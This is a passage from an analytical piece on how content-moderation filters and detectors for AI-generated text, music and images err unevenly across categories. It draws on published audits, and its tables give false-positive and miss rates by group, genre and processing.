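On GCC, CLIP-classifier wrongly flagged 18.5% of pictures of women, 28 times its rate for pictures of men. Its overall false-positive rate was 7.5%. Women appeared in 36% of the pictures, so their rate would have been about 21% if all the false positives had been pictures of women, and about nine in ten were. On MSCOCO, CLIP-distance had almost the same false-positive rate for women and men, and both were close to its overall rate.

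The table also contains a real example of the reversal illustrated by the invented filters C and D. CLIP-classifier had a higher overall false positive rate on GCC than CLIP-distance, but it flagged far fewer pictures of men and almost no pictures without people. A site for landscape photographers would therefore get fewer false alarms from CLIP-classifier. We can't tell which filter would miss more NSFW pictures, because Leu and colleagues measured only false positives. They had no reliable collection of NSFW pictures and had ethical objections to downloading one.

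Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. To see what had triggered the two CLIP-based filters, the team covered random parts of a picture and measured how the score changed. CLIP-classifier reacted mainly to faces, particularly women's faces. In one picture it focused on a woman's face although the man beside her had much more bare skin. Some GCC pictures had a more sexual tone, so a few of the false positives there may be debatable.

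All three filters flagged pictures of lighter-skinned people more often than pictures of darker-skinned people. The largest gap was again CLIP-classifier's on GCC, where it flagged 8.4% of pictures of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of pictures of darker-skinned people. GCC had about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people, and NSFW-CNN's rate for darker skin there reflects a single flagged picture. Leu and colleagues examined one trait at a time, so a different balance of women and men in the two groups could explain part of the gap.

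Only GCC had labels for age:

| Apparent age | Pictures | NSFW-CNN | CLIP-classifier | CLIP-distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 745 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| 15–29 | 2,535 | 0.9% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| 30–64 | 2,980 | 0.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 65 and over | 223 | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |

The filters don't share one weak age group. CLIP-classifier did worst on teenagers and young adults, and CLIP-distance on children. Many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes. (The paper's discussion swaps the two CLIP filters here, but these figures follow its table.)

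Food was also wrongly flagged again, as desserts had been 25 years earlier. CLIP-distance flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts, apparently because their shapes resembled some of its undisclosed concepts. The other two filters did not flag any of those pictures that showed only food. Testing only those two might have suggested that modern filters no longer make this mistake.

### Eleven kinds of unsafe image

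In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested eight image classifiers on 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for its DALL·E image generator, including violence, self-harm, hate and spam. They searched for 158 unsafe keywords in a collection of real pictures from the web and in Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated ones. Three of them labelled the results, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images. The three labellers agreed only moderately, so some apparent classifier errors are probably disagreements about the label.

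Five of the classifiers were conventional filters, most of which covered only a few categories. The other three were general-purpose models that can answer questions about a picture: GPT-4V from OpenAI, and the open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Qu and colleagues asked each of these models whether an image was safe, using three wordings of the question, and took the majority answer. All three models are now old, but people use newer ones as moderators in much the same way.

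The team reported F1 scores, which combine precision with recall, the share of unsafe images that the classifier catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. These are some of the results for the three general-purpose models:

| Model | Overall | Sexual | Shocking | Self-harm | Hate | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
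| InstructBLIP | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| LLaVA | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

GPT-4V had the best overall score but did only half as well on hateful images as on sexual ones. InstructBLIP and LLaVA had almost the same overall score but different weaknesses. LLaVA was nearly useless on spam, and InstructBLIP was much worse than LLaVA on self-harm. A website for young people might care most about self-harm, and choosing InstructBLIP for its slightly higher overall score would have given it the weaker model on that subject.

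GPT-4V's overall score was also the same, to two decimal places, on real and AI-generated images. Its scores in single categories were not:

| Images | Overall | Hate | Deception | Spam | Health | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| AI-generated | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

Large falls in some categories and large rises in others cancelled out.

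However, an F1 score is not an error rate, and it changes with the base rate because precision does. Qu and colleagues report that GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless images in the hate category and missed 14.4% of the hateful ones. Together with its F1 score, these rates imply that about 16% of the images in the category were hateful. If half had been, the same error rates would have given an F1 score of 0.75, higher than GPT-4V's overall score. The low score for hate therefore reflects the scarcity of hateful images as well as the model's mistakes, though a false positive rate of 42.5% is high whatever the base rate. Differences in base rate may also explain some of the other gaps in the tables.

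Q16, the best conventional filter on hate, wrongly flagged 16.6% of harmless images and missed 30.6% of hateful ones. It flagged fewer harmless images than GPT-4V but missed more hateful ones. Its F1 score was 0.53, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4V, but both would score about 0.75 if half the images were hateful.

Several conventional filters were trained only on real photographs. Three filters for sexual images, including NudeNet, scored between 0.65 and 0.83 on real pictures and between 0.60 and 0.73 on AI-generated ones. Qu and colleagues found that many of the misclassified AI images looked like paintings or consisted of several small pictures in a grid. To test whether these features caused the errors, they took real unsafe photographs that the filters had classified correctly and turned them into oil paintings or grids. After discarding versions whose content had changed, they had 17 originals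 and 153 variations. The filters generally got fewer right as the style became stronger or the grid finer. The sample is small, but the subject stayed the same while the style changed, so this test is better evidence that style causes errors than the comparison between real and AI-generated images.

### Tests for counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

Filters for written abuse have trouble with harmless posts that share words with hateful ones. Counter-speech, for instance, often repeats a hostile remark to answer it. Members of a group may also use a reclaimed slur among themselves as a friendly or defiant name. A general collection of posts may contain few examples of either, and its labels seldom identify them.

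HateCheck, a set of tests by Paul Röttger and colleagues, isolates such cases. Each functional test examines one ability with short texts that share a feature and have a known label. For example, the invented post "Telling someone 'your kind should leave' is shameful" should be labeled "do not flag" because it condemns the hostile words it quotes. A filter should flag the quoted remark on its own but not this post. If it flags both, it has probably reacted to the quoted words. A test for counter-speech contains only posts that should not be flagged, so the share that the filter flags is its false positive rate for that category. A test for reclaimed slurs works the same way.

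*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perspective API had fewer problems on HateCheck's functional tests than the research models that Röttger and colleagues tested, but still struggled with counter-speech, negation and reclaimed slurs. Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, part of Google's parent company, that scores comments for toxicity. HateCheck did not cover dialects or implicit hate, which insults a group without slurs or threats. A filter can therefore do well on every functional test and still fail on kinds of speech the tests leave out.

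### Five commercial moderation services

Hartmann and colleagues carried out a broader audit of Perspective and four other services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Websites send text to such a service and get back scores, then choose their own thresholds and decide what to do with the posts. Between March and August 2024, the team sent more than five million queries with text from four research collections:

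- Civil Comments has longer comments with mostly explicit abuse.
- HateXplain has short posts, also with explicit abuse.
- SBIC has real posts that often rely on stereotypes.
- ToxiGen has mostly machine-written statements, many of them implicit hate that its makers designed to be hard to detect.

In each cell of the table, the first figure is the false positive rate and the second is the false negative rate.

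| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / about 54% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

(For OpenAI on ToxiGen, the paper prints a false negative rate of 33.2%, but the accuracy it gives for the same test implies about 54%.)

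Each service's error rates depended on the collection it was tested on. Perspective wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless statements in ToxiGen and 42% of harmless posts in HateXplain. All five services had their highest false positive rate on HateXplain. Part of the reason may be that collections and services define hate speech differently and so disagree about what counts as an error, since a post can be crude without being hateful.

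Which service is best also depends on the text. Amazon had lower false positive and false negative rates than OpenAI on Civil Comments, but higher rates of both on HateXplain. The choice of threshold can't explain this by trading one kind of error for the other, because whichever service did better on a collection had lower rates of both.

Error rates can differ even more within a collection. Google's overall false positive rate on ToxiGen was 39%, but for statements about some groups it reached 99%. Google flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Its miss rate for the same group was at most 7.5%, and anyone who saw only that figure could think the filter protected the group very well.

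OpenAI's service performed more evenly across groups. Its AUC, which measures ranking across all thresholds, was 87% on ToxiGen as a whole and between 82% and 93% for the eight groups examined. The group scores mix each group's statements with an equal number from the whole collection, which probably makes the groups look more alike than they are.

Statements about one group may be harder to judge than statements about another. To separate this from the effect of the word for the group, Hartmann and colleagues took hateful and harmless sentences and replaced a neutral word for a minority group with one for a majority group, leaving the rest unchanged. For most of the minority words, most services gave the original sentences higher hate scores. The effect was strongest for words about LGBTQIA+ people, and "gay" raised the score much more than "LGBTQ+" did. Google's service showed no large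 effect for words about Muslims, though its false positive rates for that group had led the team to expect one. They suspect that other words in those posts caused the false positives.

Two of the researchers read a random sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives from HateXplain and ToxiGen. Depending on the service, counter-speech made up 6–9% of the false positives and reclaimed slurs 0–10%. These are shares of the errors, not error rates, which is why the functional tests are useful. The researchers also thought that 2–13% of the false positives were hateful, which would mean the services were right to flag them.

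Amazon, Google and the other providers can change their services at any time. Hartmann and colleagues repeated two of their experiments after about three months and got consistent results, but the rates are for the services as they were in 2024.

### Hard cases and ordinary traffic

Companies can object that auditors choose hard cases, and for some of these averages the objection is fair. ToxiGen includes statements meant to fool a filter, and Qu and colleagues found even their safe images by searching for unsafe keywords. Averages from such collections are not reliable estimates of the error rate on ordinary posts or photographs.

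The complaint is weaker against a rate for a named category. If filters block 10% of the results for "condoms", that figure holds however rare those searches are. The rate does depend on how the auditor picked items within the category. Richardson and colleagues took what the search engines returned, and Leu and colleagues used pictures that other researchers had collected and labelled. Neither team chose individual items because a filter was likely to get them wrong.

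Choosing hard cases by intuition can even make a filter look more accurate than it is. During the lawsuit over the Children's Internet Protection Act, the US Department of Justice commissioned a test that included 99 acceptable sites which the testers thought might confuse filters. Five filters blocked between 0% and 9% of them. Benjamin Edelman, an expert for the law's opponents, objected that the test left out whole categories of sites that filters blocked for no apparent reason. Heins and colleagues recount that one of his examples was a fly-fishing outfitter in Alberta. Edelman also found that filters caught 86% of the first 100 results of a search for pornography, but only 79% of results 701 to 795. A test that draws only on popular sites can therefore overstate how well filters catch pornography.

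Small samples can also hide a problem. In an earlier case about a Virginia library, the defence expert David Burt tested a filter called X-Stop on ten safe-sex sites, and it blocked none. Even if X-Stop had blocked 10% of all such sites, a sample of ten would have included no blocked sites about 35% of the time.

An audit that uses items chosen by the auditors can't measure a filter's error rate on an operator's real traffic. Hartmann and colleagues used collections in which about half the posts were hateful, whereas most websites presumably receive far more harmless posts than hateful ones. The audited error rates can be reweighted to match a website's mix of hateful and harmless posts, but this works only if the website's posts resemble those in the audit, and usually only the operator knows the mix.

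Even with logs of real requests, experts can disagree about a filter's error rate. In the lawsuit over the federal law, Cory Finnell examined the logs of public libraries and judged that about 9% of the sites one library's filter had blocked were innocent. Geoffrey Nunberg, an expert for the other side, put the figure for the same filter at 20% or more. Finnell had counted an Icelandic internet provider and a journal of obituaries as offensive. Nunberg also objected that Finnell had counted each site once, however many of its pages people had requested. Counting page requests instead raised the share of wrongful blocks above 50% at two other libraries.

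## Tests of detectors for AI-generated text, music and images

The lower a classifier's overall error rate, the lower its maximum possible error rate in any sizeable category. If the overall rate is close to zero, differences between categories may stop mattering in practice. Several companies advertise error rates that low for their detectors of AI-generated text. A false positive is human work that the detector labels as AI-generated, and a false negative is AI-generated work that it labels as human.

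### Six genres of text

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI) and a free one based on the language model RoBERTa. The free detector was trained on the output of GPT-2, a much older text generator. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and had four AI models each write a counterpart to every passage.

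The table gives the share of human passages that each detector flagged. For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold with the largest gap between the shares of AI and human passages flagged.

| Genre | Passages | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 1,000 | 967 | 0% | 0.45% | 0.25% | 53% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0.13% | 69% |
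| News | 300 | 460 | 0.08% | 1.0% | 0.26% | 78% |
| Blogs | 200 | 199 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 65% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 0.75% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 52% |
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 31% |

Pangram's false positive rate stayed below 1% in every genre, so its overall rate was a fair guide to all six. The overall rates of GPTZero and OriginalityAI were less reliable guides. GPTZero flagged about 0.7% of all human passages but 2.4% of Amazon reviews. OriginalityAI's rate averaged about 0.5% across the table but was almost five times that on restaurant reviews. Novels make up half the corpus and cause few false positives, which lowers both averages. A shop that checks only customer reviews should expect rates like those in the bottom two rows of the table.

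Like the image filters, the detectors had different weak spots: RoBERTa did best on Amazon reviews, where GPTZero did worst.

Reviews are also the shortest texts in the corpus, so the table can't separate the effect of genre from that of length. Among passages under 50 words, GPTZero flagged 3.0% of Amazon reviews and 3.3% of restaurant reviews, while Pangram flagged 1.9% and 2.5%, respectively. These rates are somewhat higher than those for all reviews, but only about 30 restaurant reviews were that short.

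Misses were also rare at the fitted thresholds. Pangram missed at most 1% of any model's passages in any genre, except Gemini 2.0 Flash's restaurant reviews, of which it missed 2%. GPTZero missed none of the résumés and up to 7% of the restaurant reviews. But when Jabarian and Imas ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites text to escape detection, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%, depending on the genre and model, while Pangram missed at most 5%.

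Fitting a separate threshold to each genre can hide differences in error rates that a customer using a single threshold would see. With a threshold of 0.5 for all genres, OriginalityAI missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. Most of the missed passages were probably from novels, because its average score for that model's novels was only 0.42 higher than for human ones. With the threshold fitted to novels, 0.0032, it missed almost none of them. Customers could fit thresholds this way only if they had labelled examples of each genre.

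Without this help, and at a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model.

### Near zero in larger collections

Other researchers have since found similarly low error rates for Pangram. The research group Epoch AI tested it in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used 20,100 web pages from a control period, when AI-written pages should have been rare. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) pooled 24 public datasets that include student essays, fiction, peer reviews and academic papers. One of that paper's twelve authors works for Pangram.

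| Test | Pangram version | Human texts | Flagged | Highest plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | May 2025 | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 4 | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03% |
| Desai and colleagues | 4.1 | 9,687 | 0 | 0.03% |

The last column gives the highest true error rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence, if the texts are independent samples of that kind of writing. Together, these tests are good evidence that a low overall error rate can hold across many ordinary kinds of English text.

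Even if a detector's true overall error rate is 0.03%, its error rate on a category that makes up 1% of the collection could be as high as 3%. The error-free results for single genres also rest on fewer texts. Jabarian and Imas used 100 restaurant reviews, and a detector with a true error rate of 3% would flag none of 100 about one time in twenty.

Detectors' results on these same web pages differed so much that it would be misleading to treat "AI detectors" as a group. An open detector flagged 1,593 of the pages (7.9%), but not the two that Pangram flagged. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, reported a smaller test in *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026). It ran ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier through five tools. Pangram attributed 0% of every article to AI, while Sidekicker.ai attributed between 71% and 100%.

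### Kinds of text outside the clean collections

Desai and colleagues calculated their false positive rate only on English documents that they trusted were written by humans. They excluded all other languages, because machine translation might have been involved, and "dirty" data such as translated web spam. This is reasonable when the aim is to count only definite errors, but the resulting rate doesn't cover a website that receives the kinds of text they excluded.

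In languages other than English, the clearer problem is that detectors miss AI-written text. Pangram 4 missed 29.2% of the AI-written texts in a non-English benchmark, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. The open detector missed about 64%.

Text that a person writes from an AI model's ideas is also difficult to classify. One dataset that Desai and colleagues used contains stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's plot. Pangram attributed 4% of a sample of these stories to AI, apparently two out of 50. Two stories are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that a story's content, as well as its wording, may affect the result.

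Detectors that agree on clean test collections can disagree on text published elsewhere. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an older version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labeled AI. GPTZero labeled 108 of those 500 human, and it labeled 10 of the other 500 AI or mixed. Nobody knows who wrote the articles, and some may combine human and AI writing. Still, 108 disagreements in 500 articles is far more than either detector's error rates on Jabarian and Imas's news passages would lead one to expect.

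### Human writing that AI has polished

The false positive rate also depends on what counts as human writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original academic abstracts from 2013–15. After an AI model lightly revised these abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. A journal that allows authors to correct their English with AI would count those flags as errors, but a teacher who forbids all AI help might not.

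Some detectors also return a "mixed" verdict, and the user has to decide how to treat it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined essays submitted before the release of ChatGPT. Pangram's false positive rate was very low when only "AI" verdicts counted as positive, but much higher when "mixed" verdicts counted too. GPTZero's rate rose only slightly.

### Essays by non-native speakers

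The best-known evidence of unequal false positive rates comes from tests of early detectors. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 5.2% of the American essays and 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

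In a collection with only one TOEFL essay in a hundred, the average false positive rate would have been about 5.8%.

The team's explanation was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each successive word. AI text tends to have low perplexity, and so does writing with a limited vocabulary. To test this, they had ChatGPT enrich the word choices in the TOEFL essays, and the average false positive rate fell to 11.8%. When they had it simplify the American essays, the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. Each essay was compared with its own revision, so differences in age or topic between the two groups can't explain these changes. The revised essays were no longer purely human, however, which makes it more surprising that detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT had edited them.

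Later results on similar essays are better but mixed. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) report that a commercial detector flagged 23.1% of the same TOEFL essays. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin itself found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its suggested minimum of 300 words. Pangram 3.3, released in May 2026, has a lower false positive rate on non-native English than earlier versions, according to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), which gives an overall rate of 0.04% but no separate figure for non-native writers.

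The gap in error rates between native and non-native writers may also depend on the language. Al Ali and colleagues tested three types of detector on Czech essays and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. Learners of Czech made many grammatical errors, which raised the perplexity of their essays above that of native pupils' essays.

### Formulaic and academic prose

Genre made a much larger difference than native language in the Czech tests. Al Ali and colleagues measured entropy, which ranks texts in the same order as perplexity but on a different scale. In their main corpus of news, magazines and books, human texts averaged 3.30 and AI texts 2.14. A simple detector could set its threshold halfway between these averages, at 2.72, and flag every text below it as AI-generated.

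The table applies that threshold to their averages and standard deviations for other human texts, assuming the scores follow bell curves. The last column gives measured results for a different detector, which they trained to recognise the words typical of AI and human texts in the main corpus.

| Human-written Czech text | Average entropy | Share below 2.72 (calculated) | Flagged by the word-based detector |
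|---|---|---|---|
| Main corpus | 3.30 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Essays by non-native students | 3.48 | 9% | 8.7% |
| Essays by native pupils | 3.19 | 17% | 6.2% |
| Online news | 2.82 | 39% | 3.4% |
| Wikipedia | 2.40 | 86% | 9.4% |
| Thesis abstracts, 2020–21 | 2.34 | 85% | 80.2% |

Both detectors would have an overall false positive rate below 2% on the kind of text used to set their rules, yet both would flag more than 80% of thesis abstracts. Their results differ on Wikipedia because predictable text doesn't necessarily contain the words that the second detector uses as signs of AI. These are simple detectors, and the commercial ones above do far better on academic English.

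Early commercial tools had milder versions of this problem. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes two studies from 2023. One found that literature reviews were especially prone to false positives, and the other found rates of up to about 8% for some types of medical journal.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, examined academic writing using matched pairs, which differ only in the feature under study. They obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, each with a version corrected by a human editor, from an editing company that one of the researchers works for. Both versions have the same author and subject, so a change in the detector's result must come from the editing.

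These are some of the false positive rates for the 13 research detectors they tested, on manuscripts from before ChatGPT:

| Detector | Original manuscripts | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

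Editing towards native English helped authors with MAGE and hurt them with Fast-DetectGPT. A non-native writer who pays for editing to avoid suspicion could therefore make matters worse, depending on which detector the reader uses. (Another table in the paper gives a larger drop for MAGE, of 13 points.)

Binoculars did extremely well on the type of text that troubled early detectors. But humans wrote all the manuscripts in this comparison, so the result doesn't show how much AI text Binoculars would detect.

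### Old novels, new stories and imitations

Famous old books are a popular test because they predate AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, ran Herman Melville's novel through Pangram in blocks and calculated that Pangram classified 44% of it as AI-generated. Brinsa warns that this figure depends on the size of the blocks and on how he combined the results. Jabarian and Imas provide much better evidence on old fiction. They tested 1,000 excerpts from English novels published before 2000, and Pangram flagged none. An old-fashioned style alone therefore doesn't seem to make Pangram flag a text, though a single well-known book could still be an exception.

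Fiction may be too broad a category to have a single error rate. OriginalityAI flagged only 0.25% of those novel excerpts, but in Epoch AI's test it flagged 16 of 165 passages by living or recent short-story writers, or 10%. In the same test, its rate was 1% on blogs and scientific writing and 4% overall. The two tests used different versions and thresholds, so the kind of fiction may not fully explain the difference. Epoch AI also took five passages from each writer, so the 16 flags could come from as few as four writers whose style tends to trigger the detector.

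False negatives varied more between genres, at least when the AI imitated a particular author. Epoch AI showed three models five passages by a human author and asked for a new piece in the same style.

| Imitations missed | Overall | Blogs | Fiction | Scientific writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 10% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 11% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| OriginalityAI | 18% | 19% | 5% | 29% |

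Pangram missed none of the passages that the models wrote from a plain prompt, but it missed 48% of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. A journal editor who relied on its results for plain prompts, or even on its average miss rate of 10% for imitations, would greatly overestimate how many of these it catches. OriginalityAI flagged human-written fiction more often than other human writing and missed fewer imitations of fiction than of other genres, as would happen if it scored fiction higher regardless of who wrote it.

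### What music detectors pick up

Music detectors analyze sound, so their results may depend more on how a recording was produced than on the composer's choices. In *Detecting AI-Generated Piano Music with a Spectrogram CNN*, Bordovský trained a small detector on 39 piano pieces from the music generator Suno and 42 human recordings. Its accuracy was suspiciously close to 100%. He found that the Suno tracks were louder and more uniform in volume, and that they contained almost nothing above 18 kHz. Either difference would let a program sort the tracks without learning anything about how pianists play. After he removed both, accuracy was less stable and ended at 89%. The human recordings still had more energy in the middle and higher frequencies, and he couldn't tell whether this came from the AI or from the way he had collected the tracks.

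Detectors can also respond to traces of the software that produces the sound. A music generator usually works with a compact code, and the decoder that turns this code into a sound wave leaves small regularities in the spectrum. Bordovský credits this explanation to researchers at the streaming service Deezer. In *What AI-Music Detectors Actually Detect*, he trained a larger detector on about 13,500 tracks from twelve generators and many human musicians. He then passed a human recording through Encodec, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs audio. The detector rated the result 97.7% likely to be AI, although the music had not changed.

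That single track gives no false positive rate, but it suggests how a detector could misclassify a whole category. If an audio engineer restores an old album with neural software, every track may carry similar traces. Remastering can also make old recordings louder and more uniform, like Suno's. Ambient music is often sparse and steady in volume, and electronic music may lack the irregularities of a microphone recording. Bordovský's piano detector was trained on no human examples from purely synthetic instruments, so it could not learn what they sound like.

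There is some evidence against this worry. When Bordovský tested the piano detector on two punk songs, one by humans and one by AI, it classified both as human with full confidence. The larger detector did the same with a track from Lyria 3, a generator it had not been trained on. Unfamiliar music may therefore lead to misses more often than to false alarms, unless it shares the traces that the detector uses to identify AI music. Neither of Bordovský's studies measured false positive rates for ambient, electronic or remastered albums, so the risk of false alarms for them remains a plausible guess.

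In *The AI Music Arms Race*, Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 30,000 tracks, a third of them human-made, and found that resampling the audio to 22.05 kHz, which removes all sound above about 11 kHz, easily fooled a commercial detector. The detector therefore depends on technical details of the file, but this result alone doesn't show that human-made tracks with a similar frequency limit are at risk of being misclassified.

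### Matched pairs in broadcast music

If the human tracks in a test are mostly jazz and the AI tracks mostly techno, a program can do well by recognising techno. Covering many genres doesn't necessarily solve this. *M6* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a music detection dataset with ten genres, but its human examples for the genre comparison come from one older collection and its AI examples from three generators. A detector could learn to tell these sources apart within every genre.

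In *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring*, López-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues (2026) avoided the genre problem by using Suno to continue human recordings, with each continuation keeping the style and instruments of the original. They built 1,647 pairs of one-minute clips from 476 pieces of production music, the kind that television companies use, and mixed in speech at realistic volumes.

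Researchers tested a small neural network that had been 99.97% accurate on clean music and three versions of a more advanced detector, SpectTTTra. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for the small network and the best SpectTTTra version.

| Part of the broadcast | Small network | Best SpectTTTra version |
|---|---|---|
| Music alone | 63% | 89% |
| Music louder than speech | 33% | 84% |
| Music and speech equally loud | 14% | 56% |
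| Music in the background | 13% | 47% |
| Music very faint | 3% | 33% |
| Whole broadcast | 28% | 61% |

Genre can't explain the fall because both members of each pair had the same genre. In a separate experiment, barely audible speech cut all the detectors' scores by about 10%. The small network also scored only 63% on the stretches without speech, perhaps because its five-second window often overlapped with speech before or after the music.

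A broadcaster would learn almost nothing useful from the 99.97% figure. An F1 score doesn't measure how many human tracks a detector flagged, and López-Ayala and colleagues split their results by loudness instead of genre. Matched pairs prevent genre from distorting a comparison between human and AI music, but finding the genres a detector handles badly would also require calculating the false positive rate for the human tracks in each genre's pairs.

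### From a small rate to a number of tracks

Deezer reported in October 2026, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. That implies very roughly 90,000 human-made tracks a day as well. Here is what different false positive rates would mean for them:

| False positive rate | Human tracks flagged per day | Per year |
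|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9 | about 3,300 |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 33,000 |
| 1% | 900 | about 330,000 |

These rates are hypothetical, not Deezer's. The company labels the tracks it identifies as AI-generated and keeps them out of its recommendations, so a musician whose track is wrongly identified could lose listeners.

The errors may also be concentrated in one kind of content. Suppose ambient music makes up 2% of human uploads, or 1,800 tracks a day, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of it and nothing else. That produces 90 false positives a day and an overall false positive rate of 0.1%. Tracks on one album usually share the same production, so those 90 errors could be nine complete ten-track albums.

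### Photographs and AI-generated images

Detectors for AI-generated images could have a similar weakness. Many image generators also use a decoder to turn a compact code into pixels, and phones and editing programs use neural networks to remove noise from real photographs or sharpen them. A detector that responds to traces of this processing might flag a heavily edited portrait and pass an unedited one. If only the real pictures in a training set are compressed files, a detector could also use compression as a shortcut, like image width in the retinopathy photographs.

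The results for music make this a reasonable suspicion about photographs, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate for them. To measure one, a tester could use matched pairs again, scoring the same real photographs before and after compression, noise removal or sharpening to see how many false positives each step adds. The tester could also give every photograph the same processing and compare landscapes, portraits and food to see whether the subject matters too. A single false positive rate from untouched camera files would not show the effect of processing or subject, and most photographs online have been compressed, sharpened or had noise removed.

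## How to design a test by category

Suppose the invented school district wants to know, before it scans pupils' accounts, how often its nudity filter will wrongly flag food, beach scenes and portraits. It can pay people to check a few thousand photographs. Depending on which photographs it picks and how it interprets the counts, the district could get a fairly precise error rate for each category or little more than another overall figure.

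### Choosing the categories

A list of categories can start from the decisions that depend on the filter. If the school will call pupils in over flagged pictures, the test needs the kinds of pictures that pupils store, such as swimming lessons, team photographs and art coursework. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, propose a short standard document to accompany every released model. It would list the factors that could plausibly affect performance, such as the people shown, the camera and the lighting, and separately list the factors that the developers tested. Their sample document for a smile detector lists skin type, lens and lighting as relevant but reports results only by age and gender, because the public test pictures had no labels for the rest. If an auditor keeps both lists, readers are less likely to assume that an untested category is safe.

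An auditor can find further categories by asking which innocent content shares the features that the classifier relies on. Common sense about nudity suggests swimwear, but Forsyth and Fleck's program looked for skin-like colours, faint texture and parallel edges, which also suggests desserts, sandstone and perhaps pine furniture. Outsiders who can't inspect a commercial filter can still get some idea of its features from a few dozen trial pictures, as long as they keep those pictures out of the final test.

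Past complaints are a third source, but they are useful only for naming categories. An error rate calculated from complaints can be badly wrong, and collecting more of them doesn't help. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, showed this using chatbot conversations in which users had scored every response. They drew samples that were about twice as likely to include a response if the user had rejected it, then estimated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. The estimates were off by about the same amount whatever the sample size. As samples grew, the 95% intervals shrank around the wrong value, so they contained the true one much less than 95% of the time. At the image-sharing company Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted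 Sampling and LLM Labeling*, found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the share of views that went to forbidden content.

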